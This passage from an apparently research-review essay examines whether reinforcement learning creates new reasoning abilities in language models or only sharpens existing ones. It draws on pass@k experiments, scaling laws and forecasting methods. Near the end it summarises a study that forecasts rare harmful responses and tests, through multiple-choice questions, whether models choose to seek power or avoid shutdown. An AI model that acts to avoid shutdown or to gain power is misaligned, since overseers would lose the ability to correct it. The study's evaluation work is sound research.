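Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that sharpening results from the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before reinforcement learning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of known composition and saved checkpoints throughout. From each checkpoint, they trained one model with reinforcement learning alone, one with supervised fine-tuning alone, and one with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

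After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning raised first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 percent and also raised pass@32 substantially. In the standard sequence, fine-tuning came first and raised pass@32, then reinforcement learning lowered it slightly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving few new ones to find through reinforcement learning.

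However, from about 10 billion tokens onwards, both routes reached similar pass@32. The apparent contrast between expansion and sharpening depends partly on the starting point. When reinforcement learning is applied directly to the raw checkpoint, the whole rise is attributed to it, whereas in the standard sequence fine-tuning has already produced most of that rise. Fine-tuning on about 23 solutions per question, instead of one, gave higher pass@32 than direct reinforcement learning.

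The test conditions weaken the result further. The raw checkpoints could not reliably follow a question-and-answer format, so the researchers gave them eight worked examples in the prompt, while the trained models got none. Some of the gain may come from learning the format. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the paper's companion blog post, reports that for the earliest checkpoints the researchers ran four random seeds and reported the best. In an unfavourable run at 4 billion tokens, pass@32 fell.

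Pretraining still affected how much reinforcement learning could add. On the harder MATH benchmark, direct reinforcement learning did worse than fine-tuning. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining data made the gains from reinforcement learning much larger, but quadrupling the model's size did not.

### A search agent's two attempts against sixteen

The experiments so far mostly use single written answers. Databricks AI Research's *KARL* (2026) applies the same test to agents that search a document collection over many steps. The researchers started from the openly available model GLM 4.5 Air and used three rounds of reinforcement learning to train one agent to write biomedical reports. On average, the best of two attempts at a question by the trained agent scored higher than the best of sixteen by the original model.

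The Databricks researchers describe this as solving, in two attempts, problems that the original model cannot solve in sixteen. But the test has only 65 questions, and a report earns partial credit for each required point it covers. If training made every report somewhat more complete, the average score would rise in the same way without any question going from failure to success.

A second agent, trained to find a person or thing that satisfies several clues, gives more direct evidence because its answers are either right or wrong. After training, the agent answered 37.2 percent of the prompts that the original model had failed sixteen times correctly at least once in sixteen attempts. The researchers had removed those prompts from the training data, so the agent could not have learned the answers from it.

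Part of this improvement came from better summaries of the search history, which both models had to write when the history grew too long. The original model scored 0.44 with its own summaries and 0.54 with the trained agent's, close to the 0.57 that the trained agent scored with its own summaries. As the compositional view predicts, making one weak step more reliable can greatly raise the success rate of a search with many steps.

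### What pass@k can show

The softmax function gives every token a nonzero probability, so every string within the length limit, including every correct solution, has a nonzero probability too. Saying that the base model "could not" reach a solution can therefore only mean that it did not find one within a stated sampling budget.

A stated sampling budget must also specify the sampling settings. Yue and colleagues, like Bansal and colleagues, sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes improbable tokens even rarer. A token that is 1,000 times less likely than another at a temperature of 1 becomes 100,000 times less likely at 0.6. Yue and colleagues also discarded the least likely tokens at each step, so some solutions to which the model gave a nonzero probability could never appear.

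If n independent attempts all fail, the success probability is probably below about 3/n. More exactly, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

| Failed attempts | Highest success probability consistent with them |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% |
| 16,384 | 0.02% |

Sixteen failures are therefore weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. Suppose the original search agent solves a problem 3 percent of the time. It has a 61 percent chance of failing all sixteen attempts, and a second batch of sixteen then has a 39 percent chance of containing a success. If most of the failed prompts were like this one, an unchanged model could produce a figure close to the 37.2 percent in *KARL*. Running the original model a second time would show how much of the change was due to chance. The agent certainly improved, since a third of the partly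 solved prompts became fully solved and few solved ones got worse, but sixteen attempts can't show whether it learned to solve new problems or became more reliable on those it could already solve.

Chance also affects larger tests, because a problem with a success probability near 1/n may be solved in one batch and not in the next. If two models were equally capable, chance should produce about as many gains as losses. ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses are too lopsided to fit that pattern. The AIME lists of Yue and colleagues are less conclusive, because only four problems changed. All four favoured the base model, which would happen one time in 16 if each change were equally likely to favour either model.

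Large sampling budgets also make it easier to reach a correct answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on about 64 percent of problems, and in 8,192 attempts on more than 99.9 percent. Wu and colleagues found that, with 8,192 attempts on AIME 2024, the starting model scored 93.3 percent and a ProRL model scored 83.3 percent. Models don't guess uniformly, but a sharpened model gives less varied wrong answers, so it is less likely to be right by accident. Its lower score at this budget need not mean that it has lost any sound solutions. Programs are much harder to guess because they must pass several tests, so the crossing curves in coding are better evidence.

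To check whether correct answers came from guessing, Yue and colleagues read solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems, and they found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that the model could guess without reasoning, they found at least one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case.

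Readers can also miss errors in solutions. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and twice 234 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, and the model reaches the right answer, 73. The solution is some evidence of ability because its method was sound in the end, but a strict step-by-step check would have rejected it.

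### Elicited and created capability

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose definitions that take these limits into account. A model's accessible support is the set of behaviours it can practically produce under finite budgets. Training elicits a capability if it makes a behaviour within that support more reliable, and creates one if it adds a behaviour to the support. The distinction doesn't depend on the training method, so fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can create a capability, and reinforcement learning may only elicit one.

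Their argument borrows the idea of free energy from physics. Training seeks a high reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the base model, much as a physical system balances energy against entropy. If R is the reward for a response y to a prompt x, p0(y|x) is the base model's probability of that response, and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible distribution is

q(y|x) = p0(y|x) · e^(R/β) / Z,

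where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training in this idealised form only reweights what the base model could already write.

In the formulas of Cheng, Huang and colleagues, the odds of success rise by a factor of e^(1/β), so reweighting has hardly any practical limit. With β = 0.05, a base model that succeeds once in a billion attempts would then succeed about a third of the time. The obstacle is finding that success, because no realistic training run would sample it.

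Li and Liu therefore distinguish rare solutions that appear with more sampling from solutions behind a "barrier", which require a series of improbable intermediate steps. Amplifying rare solutions is elicitation, while crossing a barrier requires changing how the model generates attempts, for example through search, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that bring in new information.

The definition needs to be more precise before anyone can measure it, and Li and Liu say that they do not offer a single way to estimate accessible support. Their budgets cover optimisation as well as sampling. If the optimisation budget included the reinforcement learning run under test, everything the run reached would count as accessible from the start, and training could never create a new capability. A usable test therefore has to measure the base model before that run. Wu and colleagues count a question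 as accessible when the total probability of all correct responses exceeds a chosen threshold ε, so the result depends on ε. A problem that the base model solves once in 5,000 attempts will usually look like a created capability in a test with 256 attempts and an elicited one in a test with 16,384.

### Expansion with every step checked

Some of the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can reach solutions the base model could not comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). A small 12-layer model was pretrained on symbol replacements that each followed a known rule, such as turning "dff" into "b" or the reverse. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time would exceed this limit, so the model had to find legitimate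 shortcuts or cheat.

The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts per problem. These 32,768 failures put its average success probability on these problems below about one in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems in both groups within 16 attempts.

The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, so the model could also have earned it with illegal replacements. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every replacement against the rules. From around the 5,000th training iteration, the model increasingly used shortcuts that validly combined several steps into one, and by about the 12,500th these outnumbered single steps. A model trained by imitating its own successful attempts wrote many more illegal replacements, probably because it also copied the errors in those attempts.

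The researchers also varied the pretraining data. When pretraining favoured reductions more strongly, valid shortcuts emerged earlier and more often. However, this change made reductions both more frequent and more likely to follow one another. In a control with the same overall frequency of reductions but fewer in a row, the shortcuts largely failed to emerge. The frequency of single steps was therefore a poor predictor of whether shortcuts would emerge. Supporters of the frequency view could count sequences of steps instead, but they would have to specify the sequence length in advance.

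Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result in Qwen3-4B, which they first fine-tuned to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the token limit and rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning then let it solve 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. It also used one kind of shortcut that training had never required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

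In both experiments, however, the hard problems are hard because of the token limit. A model that can simplify one gate at a time might solve many of them if it could use more tokens. Reinforcement learning added a shorter method, which is new in the sense that the starting model almost never used it. The experiments don't show that the trained model can solve problems the starting model couldn't solve with any number of tokens.

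### Why the results differ

The main comparisons are easier to reconcile side by side:

| Starting model | What it was trained on | Attempts allowed | Change in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and Llama base models, 7 to 32 billion parameters | mostly school and competition mathematics | 128 to 1,024 | lower |
| ProRL's starting model, 1.5 billion, after learning from DeepSeek-R1 | prolonged training | 1,024 to 16,384 | higher on some puzzles, lower overall |
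| Pretraining checkpoints, 1 billion | grade-school mathematics | 32 | higher |
| The same checkpoints after fine-tuning on the same questions | grade-school mathematics | 32 | slightly lower |
| GLM 4.5 Air | searching documents | 16 | higher |
| Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning on single steps | simplifying circuits | 1,024 before, 16 after | higher |

What a model has learned before reinforcement learning explains much of the disagreement. Reinforcement learning reaches fewer new solutions when the model has already learned complete solutions to similar tasks. Fine-tuning doesn't always prevent new solutions, because Qwen3-4B reached them after learning only single steps. Cheng, Yin and colleagues found the same in a model that had learned to recall facts and read passages separately. Prior learning also helps explain why Yue and colleagues, who studied models with no separate fine-tuning stage,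 found that reinforcement learning made solutions the models could already reach more likely. Those models could already solve 96 percent of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so training could add little.

The difficulty of the training tasks matters too. In Zhang and colleagues' depth experiment, only problems slightly deeper than those in pretraining led to expansion. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on five public models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Standard reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They then used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what each model could solve, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and applied reinforcement learning again. After three rounds of this, pass@256 was 9.8 points above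 the base models. Because the solutions came from outside the model, this doesn't show that reinforcement learning can expand coverage alone, but a few examples near each model's limit seem to have helped it do so.

Training for longer has opposite effects in different settings. Coverage kept falling in the 450-step run of Yue and colleagues, while the search agent's best-of-k scores improved with every round. In the symbol task, training at first only made single steps more reliable. Longer training probably helps when the tasks keep rewarding methods the model has only begun to use, and narrows coverage when the model can already earn most of the available reward.

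Yue and colleagues found that the curves cross at tens or hundreds of attempts, but Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 and the *KARL* comparisons at 16, so their curves might also cross with more attempts. Sampling the same checkpoints 1,024 times would show whether this happens for the mathematics models. It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning alone can expand coverage in competition mathematics as it does on puzzles and artificial tasks. In competition mathematics, ProRL gained 9 questions and lost 62.

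### An experiment that could decide

The symbol-replacement study already uses known pretraining data and checks every step. A decisive version would separately vary how often the pretraining text contains each step, each pair of consecutive steps and each complete type of solution. It would omit some types of solution from the text but include all their steps often.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers would sample the base model 16,384 times per problem at several temperatures, with worked examples of the format and a generous token limit. They would repeat the batch to measure how many problems switch between solved and unsolved by chance. After training, they would test the model on the same problems with the same settings. A solution would count only if every step was valid. They would need several random seeds, because results from the early checkpoints of Bansal and colleagues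 varied so much from run to run. Training should continue well past the point where average reward levels off, with tests along the way for gains and losses.

If the model went from producing no valid solutions of an absent type in either batch to producing them regularly, training would have expanded its abilities relative to that budget, and the frequency of whole solutions could not explain the gain. The researchers could then check whether the new solutions appeared sooner when their rarest step, or rarest pair of steps, was more common in pretraining. If so, the frequency of those steps or pairs would still explain learning. If the timing instead correlated with how often the model succeeded on slightly easier problems, regardless of pretraining frequency, success probability would be the better explanation.

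## Whether any replacement for frequency can be measured before training

An experiment like this could explain why a model learned a new solution, but only after training was over. Developers also want to predict what a model will learn before they train it. In the quantization model, anyone with the pretraining text could do this by counting the uses of a skill and working out from that frequency when a model would learn it.

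A replacement for frequency has to meet the same standard: researchers must be able to measure it before reinforcement learning starts, it must predict which skills a model will gain and when, and its predictions must hold for new models. Existing measurements predict average scores fairly well but are much worse at predicting which problems a model will learn to solve.

### Average accuracy and pretraining loss

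To find out how pretraining affects the results of reinforcement learning, researchers have to repeat both stages many times, which is very expensive with ordinary language models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations of a position before choosing a move. In reinforcement learning, the models solved chess puzzles and earned a reward only if every move matched the solution. The models' reasoning consisted entirely of chess moves.

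Shen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning 36 times, starting from models of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters) with different amounts of pretraining. They fitted the log-linear law to each run, with 10^20 operations as the reference compute. The fit gives R_ref, the share of puzzles the model solves at the first attempt after that much reinforcement learning, and B, the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. They used puzzles of intermediate difficulty for the fits because the stronger models were so close to their ceiling on easy puzzles that a straight line no longer described their progress.

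R_ref depended closely on the pretraining loss L, which here is the model's average error in predicting human games outside its training data. The fitted curve is roughly

R_ref = 0.03 + 130 · e^(−12.85·L).

According to this curve, a model with a loss of 0.6 ends up solving about 9 percent of the puzzles, and one with a loss of 0.5 about 24 percent. The slope B rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84) and depended less on model size, so models with more pretraining data improved faster during reinforcement learning.

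Pretraining loss predicted accuracy after reinforcement learning better than accuracy before it. An exponential curve explained 98 percent of the variation in R_ref but only 70 percent of the variation in accuracy straight after fine-tuning. This may be because fine-tuning adapted some models better than others to the new reasoning format, and reinforcement learning evened out the differences.

The law also held up on runs that Shen and colleagues left out of the fit. When they left out one run at a time, the typical error was 1.0 percentage point using the run's measured pretraining loss, and 1.9 points when they predicted that loss from the model's size and number of tokens. When they left out all runs of one size, the error was between 1.3 and 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the largest, which required extrapolating beyond the sizes in the fit. On four further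 runs with two new sizes, 32 and 410 million parameters, the error was 1.7 points with the measured loss and 2.3 with the predicted loss.

The law predicts changes in accuracy during a run less reliably. When Shen and colleagues predicted the pretraining loss as well, a flat line at the run's average accuracy would have fitted at least half of the left-out runs better than the predicted curve. They point out that accuracy hardly changed in some runs, so even small errors look large by this measure. This is a fair defence of the law as a forecast of the accuracy a model reaches, but the timing of the changes remains uncertain.

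Pretraining loss may depend on skill frequency rather than be an alternative to it. In the quantization model, loss is a sum over the skills a model lacks, with each skill weighted by its frequency. So if frequency acts through the base model, we would expect loss and later accuracy to be closely linked. But two models with the same loss can lack different skills, so we cannot tell from loss alone which skills will appear.

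Shen and colleagues also tested whether the pattern extends to text. They pretrained one language model with about a billion parameters, mostly on mathematical text, and took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens. They then gave each checkpoint the same fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. As in chess, checkpoints with lower loss became more accurate, and those with more pretraining tokens improved faster.

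Shen and colleagues call this a qualitative case study. Within a single pretraining run, loss falls as the number of tokens rises, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also does not test whether the law holds when the text changes. Akter and colleagues pretrained two models on equal amounts of text, and the models finished 19 points apart because only one had reasoning data in its mixture.

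### Opposite changes on different puzzles

Reinforcement learning did not improve the chess models evenly. Shen and colleagues estimated the probability that one model with 50 million parameters gave to every legal move before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually already among the model's three most probable moves, and training made it more likely. On harder puzzles, training more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5 percent into the top three. It also more often strengthened a wrong move that was already probable, while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

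The moves that climbed into the top three are evidence against the simplest form of sharpening, in which training raises every move's probability to the same power and rescales the results. That operation never changes the order of the moves. If the correct move has a probability of 4 percent and a wrong move has 40 percent, this kind of sharpening makes the correct move even rarer.

These moves are weaker evidence for expansion. Shen and colleagues describe them as nearly absent before reinforcement learning, but a model that picks a move 4 percent of the time has a 93 percent chance of picking it at least once in 64 attempts. A pass@k test with a large k would count such a move as one the model could already find. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed almost flat during reinforcement learning and sometimes fell slightly, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the mixture of helpful and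 harmful changes.

### Choosing among fine-tuned models

Developers often must choose among several fine-tuned versions of a model for reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found that the most accurate version is often the wrong choice. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. Eight passes over the same fine-tuning examples gave higher accuracy than two passes, but lower accuracy after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the shortest examples raised accuracy faster than fine-tuning on random ones, but also led to lower accuracy after reinforcement learning.

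Two other measurements predicted the final result better. One is pass@64. The other is the loss on reasoning examples that the researchers held back from fine-tuning, which rises when a model starts to memorise its training examples. This table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy after reinforcement learning:

| What differed in fine-tuning | Model | Predicted from pass@1 | From held-out loss | From pass@64 |
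|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Researchers cannot use held-out loss to compare models fine-tuned on different kinds of examples, because the loss also depends on how closely the held-out examples resemble each training set. Pass@64 avoids this problem. It probably predicts the results of reinforcement learning better than pass@1 does because it counts problems that the model solves only occasionally, and the training can teach the model to solve those reliably.

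A good ranking does not guarantee an accurate forecast of the final score. Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line to half of the fine-tuned models and used it to predict the other half. For Mistral models that differed in the number of examples and passes, pass@64 ranked the models well but explained only 57 percent of the variation in final accuracy. Fitting the line also requires developers to run reinforcement learning on some versions first.

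It is also unclear how well these predictors work on other base models. Kang and colleagues tried a third, Qwen3-4B, but left it out of these comparisons because its fine-tuned versions all reached similar accuracy after reinforcement learning. Those versions had varied widely in accuracy before reinforcement learning, and this earlier accuracy appeared unrelated to their final accuracy.

### Gains on single problems

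A developer who can predict an average may still not know which problems will improve. Duan (2026) tested this in *What Will Post-Training Fix?* with eighteen training runs on two base models, each with 1.5 billion parameters. Eight runs started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions. The other ten started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics. Most of the resulting models were public ones that different groups had trained with reinforcement learning. For two of the runs, Duan instead trained the distilled model to imitate one of the public models.

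Duan tested the models on up to 1,532 competition problems, after removing problems that appeared in several public training sets. The base models made 256 attempts at most problems, and the trained models made 64. The gain on a problem is the trained model's success rate minus the base model's.

The main analysis covers only problems that the base model solved at least once but no more than about 10 percent of the time. Without this restriction, the results would partly reflect how much room each problem left for improvement, since a model that already succeeds 95 percent of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points. On problems that the distilled model solved more than half the time, its starting success rate and its gain correlated at −0.79. The restriction also excluded every problem that the base model never solved, so the study does not cover the cases where reinforcement learning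 might have produced expansion.

This left 156 problems for the distilled model and 395 for the mathematics model. The mathematics model often failed to give a final answer, so training could raise its score just by fixing that. Duan therefore kept only the 249 problems on which at most a quarter of its attempts lacked a final answer.

If a measurement correlates weakly with the gains, either the measurement is poor or the gains are mostly random. Duan separated these possibilities with a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any predictor could be expected to reach. The calculation starts by dividing the runs into two equal groups and averaging the gain on each problem within each group. If r is the correlation between the two sets of averages, taken over all possible divisions, the reliability of the average over all runs is

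R = 2r / (1 + r),

and the ceiling is √R. If the two halves have a correlation of 0.68, for example, the reliability is 0.81 and the ceiling is 0.9. Even perfect knowledge of the pattern that the runs share would not give a correlation of 1, because the measured averages still contain some noise.

Using only runs from independent groups, Duan found ceilings of 0.89 for the distilled model and 0.90 for the mathematics model. Some of this agreement is artificial because each gain is measured from the same estimate of the base model's success rate, so an error in that estimate shifts all the gains on a problem together. With separate estimates for the two halves, the ceilings were 0.80 and 0.84. The pattern of gains across problems was therefore strongly consistent between runs, even though the groups had used different data and algorithms.

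Measurements available before training came nowhere near this ceiling. Several of them require a correct solution that the base model did not write, so Duan took solutions from a larger related model and computed how probable the base model found them. The table gives each measurement's correlation with the average gain on the 127 and 191 problems for which the larger model found a solution:

| Measurement before training | Distilled model | Mathematics model |
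|---|---|---|
| Base model's success rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average log-probability of the solution's tokens | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Log-probability of the whole solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Log-probability of its least likely token | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Number of tokens outside the base model's top 16 choices | −0.51 | −0.10 |
| Length of the solution | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Larger model's success rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
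| All measurements combined | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling on these problems | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The share of explainable variance that a measurement accounts for is its squared correlation divided by the reliability R. The best measurement in the table accounts for 30 percent for the distilled model and 24 percent for the mathematics model. The base model's own success rate accounts for only about 4 and 10 percent, respectively.

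This result counts against the view that success probability controls learning, though the test was not entirely fair. The equations in which learning time grows as 1/p0 describe a task the model practises, but Duan's problems were not in the training sets he checked, so the gains probably came from practice on other problems. Random error also weakens the correlation, because overestimating the base model's success rate makes the gain look smaller by the same amount. Still, developers commonly use success rates to choose training problems, and Duan's results suggest that these rates are a weak guide to which other problems will improve.

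For the distilled model, the probability of the least likely token in a correct solution predicted gains better than the average token probability did. We would expect this if a single very improbable step can keep a model from reaching an otherwise familiar solution. The difference was much smaller for the mathematics model.

Final accuracy was easier to predict than gains. The same measurements accounted for 54 and 58 percent of its explainable variance, mainly because a model that starts better on a problem tends to finish better on it. A predictor tested only against final accuracy can therefore look useful even if it predicts gains poorly.

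Duan also checked whether the kind of problem mattered. A language model labelled each problem by topic, number of steps, need for a key insight and several other features, but together these labels accounted for only 2 percent of the explainable variance. For the distilled model, there was also almost no correlation (0.04) between a problem's similarity to the public training problems and the model's gain on it. That counts against the simple account that models improve most on problems like those they practise. But the comparison used short strings of letters, so it would miss the similarity between problems that share a method but differ in wording.

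Another trained model was the best predictor of a run's gains, and it predicted gains better than the best measurement of the base model for 17 of the 18 runs. For the distilled model, the gains in one run had an average correlation of 0.52 with the gains in a run from a different group, compared with 0.36 for the best measurement of the base model and 0.38 for the larger model's success rate. For the mathematics model, the corresponding correlations were 0.34, 0.17 and 0.22.

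This is useful to a developer who plans to train the same base model again, but unlike frequency, it can't be measured until the base model has been trained. The gains also did not carry over from one base model to the other. On 152 problems that both models sometimes solved, the two models' average gains had a correlation of only 0.25.

This low correlation is hard to explain by pretraining frequency, because the two models share their pretraining. DeepSeek made the distilled model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on long written solutions. This fine-tuning must have changed which problems later training could improve. The test conditions may also have contributed to the low correlation, because the distilled model could write almost 32,000 tokens per attempt and the mathematics model only about 3,000.

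Even a perfect predictor of the shared pattern would leave most of the variation in a single run's gains unexplained. The pattern accounted for 28 percent of that variation for the distilled model and 36 percent for the mathematics model, and sampling noise accounted for another 5 and 7 percent, respectively. Most of the remainder was specific to the run, so to predict a run's gains, a developer would need to know about the planned training as well as the base model.

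### Why the average is easier to predict

An average can be easier to predict than its parts. Suppose a forecaster predicts the gain on each of 1,000 problems and is typically wrong by 10 points. If the errors are independent, the forecast of the average gain will typically be wrong by about 0.3 points. The chess law's accuracy is therefore compatible with the weak predictions for single mathematics problems.

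In pretraining, too, average loss falls smoothly while individual skills improve abruptly, and the quantization model explains both with one set of skill frequencies. In reinforcement learning, researchers have laws for average performance but no equivalent of skill frequency for individual problems.

Duan's noise ceiling shows that the gains are regular enough for such a number to exist, at least for a given base model. But the number would have to describe the model and the problem together, so researchers would have to remeasure it for each new base model, and perhaps after each round of fine-tuning.

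### Forecasting rare and dangerous behaviour

The problem is most serious for abilities that a model shows very rarely. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 100,000 attempts, a test with a few hundred attempts will almost certainly miss it. The ability could still appear once many people use the model, and further training might make it common.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from small tests. For each query, they measure the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, even if that probability is far too small for the behaviour to appear in a few attempts. They then look at how the highest probability grows as they add queries. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, they assume that

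−log Q(n) = A · n^(−c)

for large n, where A and c are constants. They fit this relation to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10^−8 probability of causing a failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the highest probability will be 1 percent among 10,000 queries and 10 percent among 100,000. A developer could predict this risk before observing any failures.

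Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Some of the other forecasts were far off, and the average error across all forecasts was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ones.

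They also applied the method to multiple-choice questions in which a model could choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. They varied the instructions that set the model's role, and their method was again more accurate than the simpler one. However, a model's answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

For repeated attempts at a single task, Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, extrapolate the scores that a separate reward model gives to each answer. They assume that the highest scores follow the upper tail of a normal distribution, whatever the rest of the scores look like. After estimating its mean μ and standard deviation σ from the top tenth of a small sample, they predict the best score in N attempts as

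μ + σ · E(N),

where E(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. If μ is 10 and σ is 2, the predicted best score is about 15 with 100 attempts and 17.7 with 10,000. Li and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the initial sample grows, provided that the assumption about the tail is correct.

Both methods need more information than a pass or a fail. A reward model gives every answer a score, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. If attempts are scored only 0 or 1 and all of them fail, there are no high scores to extrapolate from. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by computing the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword. A forecaster can't do that for a solution that nobody has written yet. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full responses per query and correctly predicted 75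 percent of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

### Why tail estimates fail when training changes the model

Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. They did not test what happens when users change their behaviour, and they kept the model fixed. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so an estimate of the old model's success rate may be far from the new model's.

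A forecaster could correct for this if training multiplied the odds of success on every task by the same factor. Among rarely solved problems, those with the highest starting success rates would then gain the most, so starting success and gain would be strongly correlated. Duan found only a weak correlation. In the run that Yue and colleagues tracked, first-attempt accuracy rose while pass@256 fell, so training raised the success rate on some problems and made other, rarely solved problems even less likely to be solved.

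The error is larger when training teaches a model to combine steps it already knows. In the earlier example of a model that knows every step but usually fails to connect them, practice on two-step problems raised success on four-step problems from one in 8,000 to about half. Even an accurate estimate of the original rate would have been too low by a factor of about 4,000 after training. Extrapolation can therefore help a developer estimate the risk of releasing a finished model to many users, but it predicts poorly what another round of reinforcement learning will add.

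### What a forecaster would need to know

A forecaster would need success rates on a series of related tasks of increasing difficulty, with enough attempts to measure rare successes. For tasks the model never completes, tests of the individual steps could show whether it is missing a skill or only failing to combine the ones it has. The test format matters because raw pretraining checkpoints like those of Bansal and colleagues can fail by not following the question-and-answer format.

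The forecaster would also have to know which tasks the planned training includes, how often each one appears, how the automatic check works, how many rollouts the model makes per task and how much compute the developer will use. A short trial run on the same base model would help, since Duan found that other runs were the best guide to a new one. Finally, the forecaster would need to know how many tokens and attempts the finished model can use, and which tools it will have.

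Researchers can obtain much of this for open models. Shen and colleagues released their models, data and code, and Duan could compare test problems with the training sets behind several public runs. One of those sets contained 89 percent of the problems that Duan had considered taking from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. Without access to that set, he could have mistaken the effect of training on those problems for a general improvement in mathematics.

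If a developer keeps its reinforcement-learning tasks private, outsiders cannot make this check, calculate how often the model practised a skill, or tell whether success on a new task came from direct training or from combining simpler abilities. Describing the tasks by subject would help only a little, because even detailed labels hardly predicted gains in Duan's study. Outsiders would need the tasks themselves, or at least success rates on them before and after training.

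Without such information, a forecaster can still plot test scores against release dates and extend the line. But this trend includes no training variables, so if a new model scores above it, the forecaster cannot tell from the dates alone whether the cause is better pretraining, more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or better tools.
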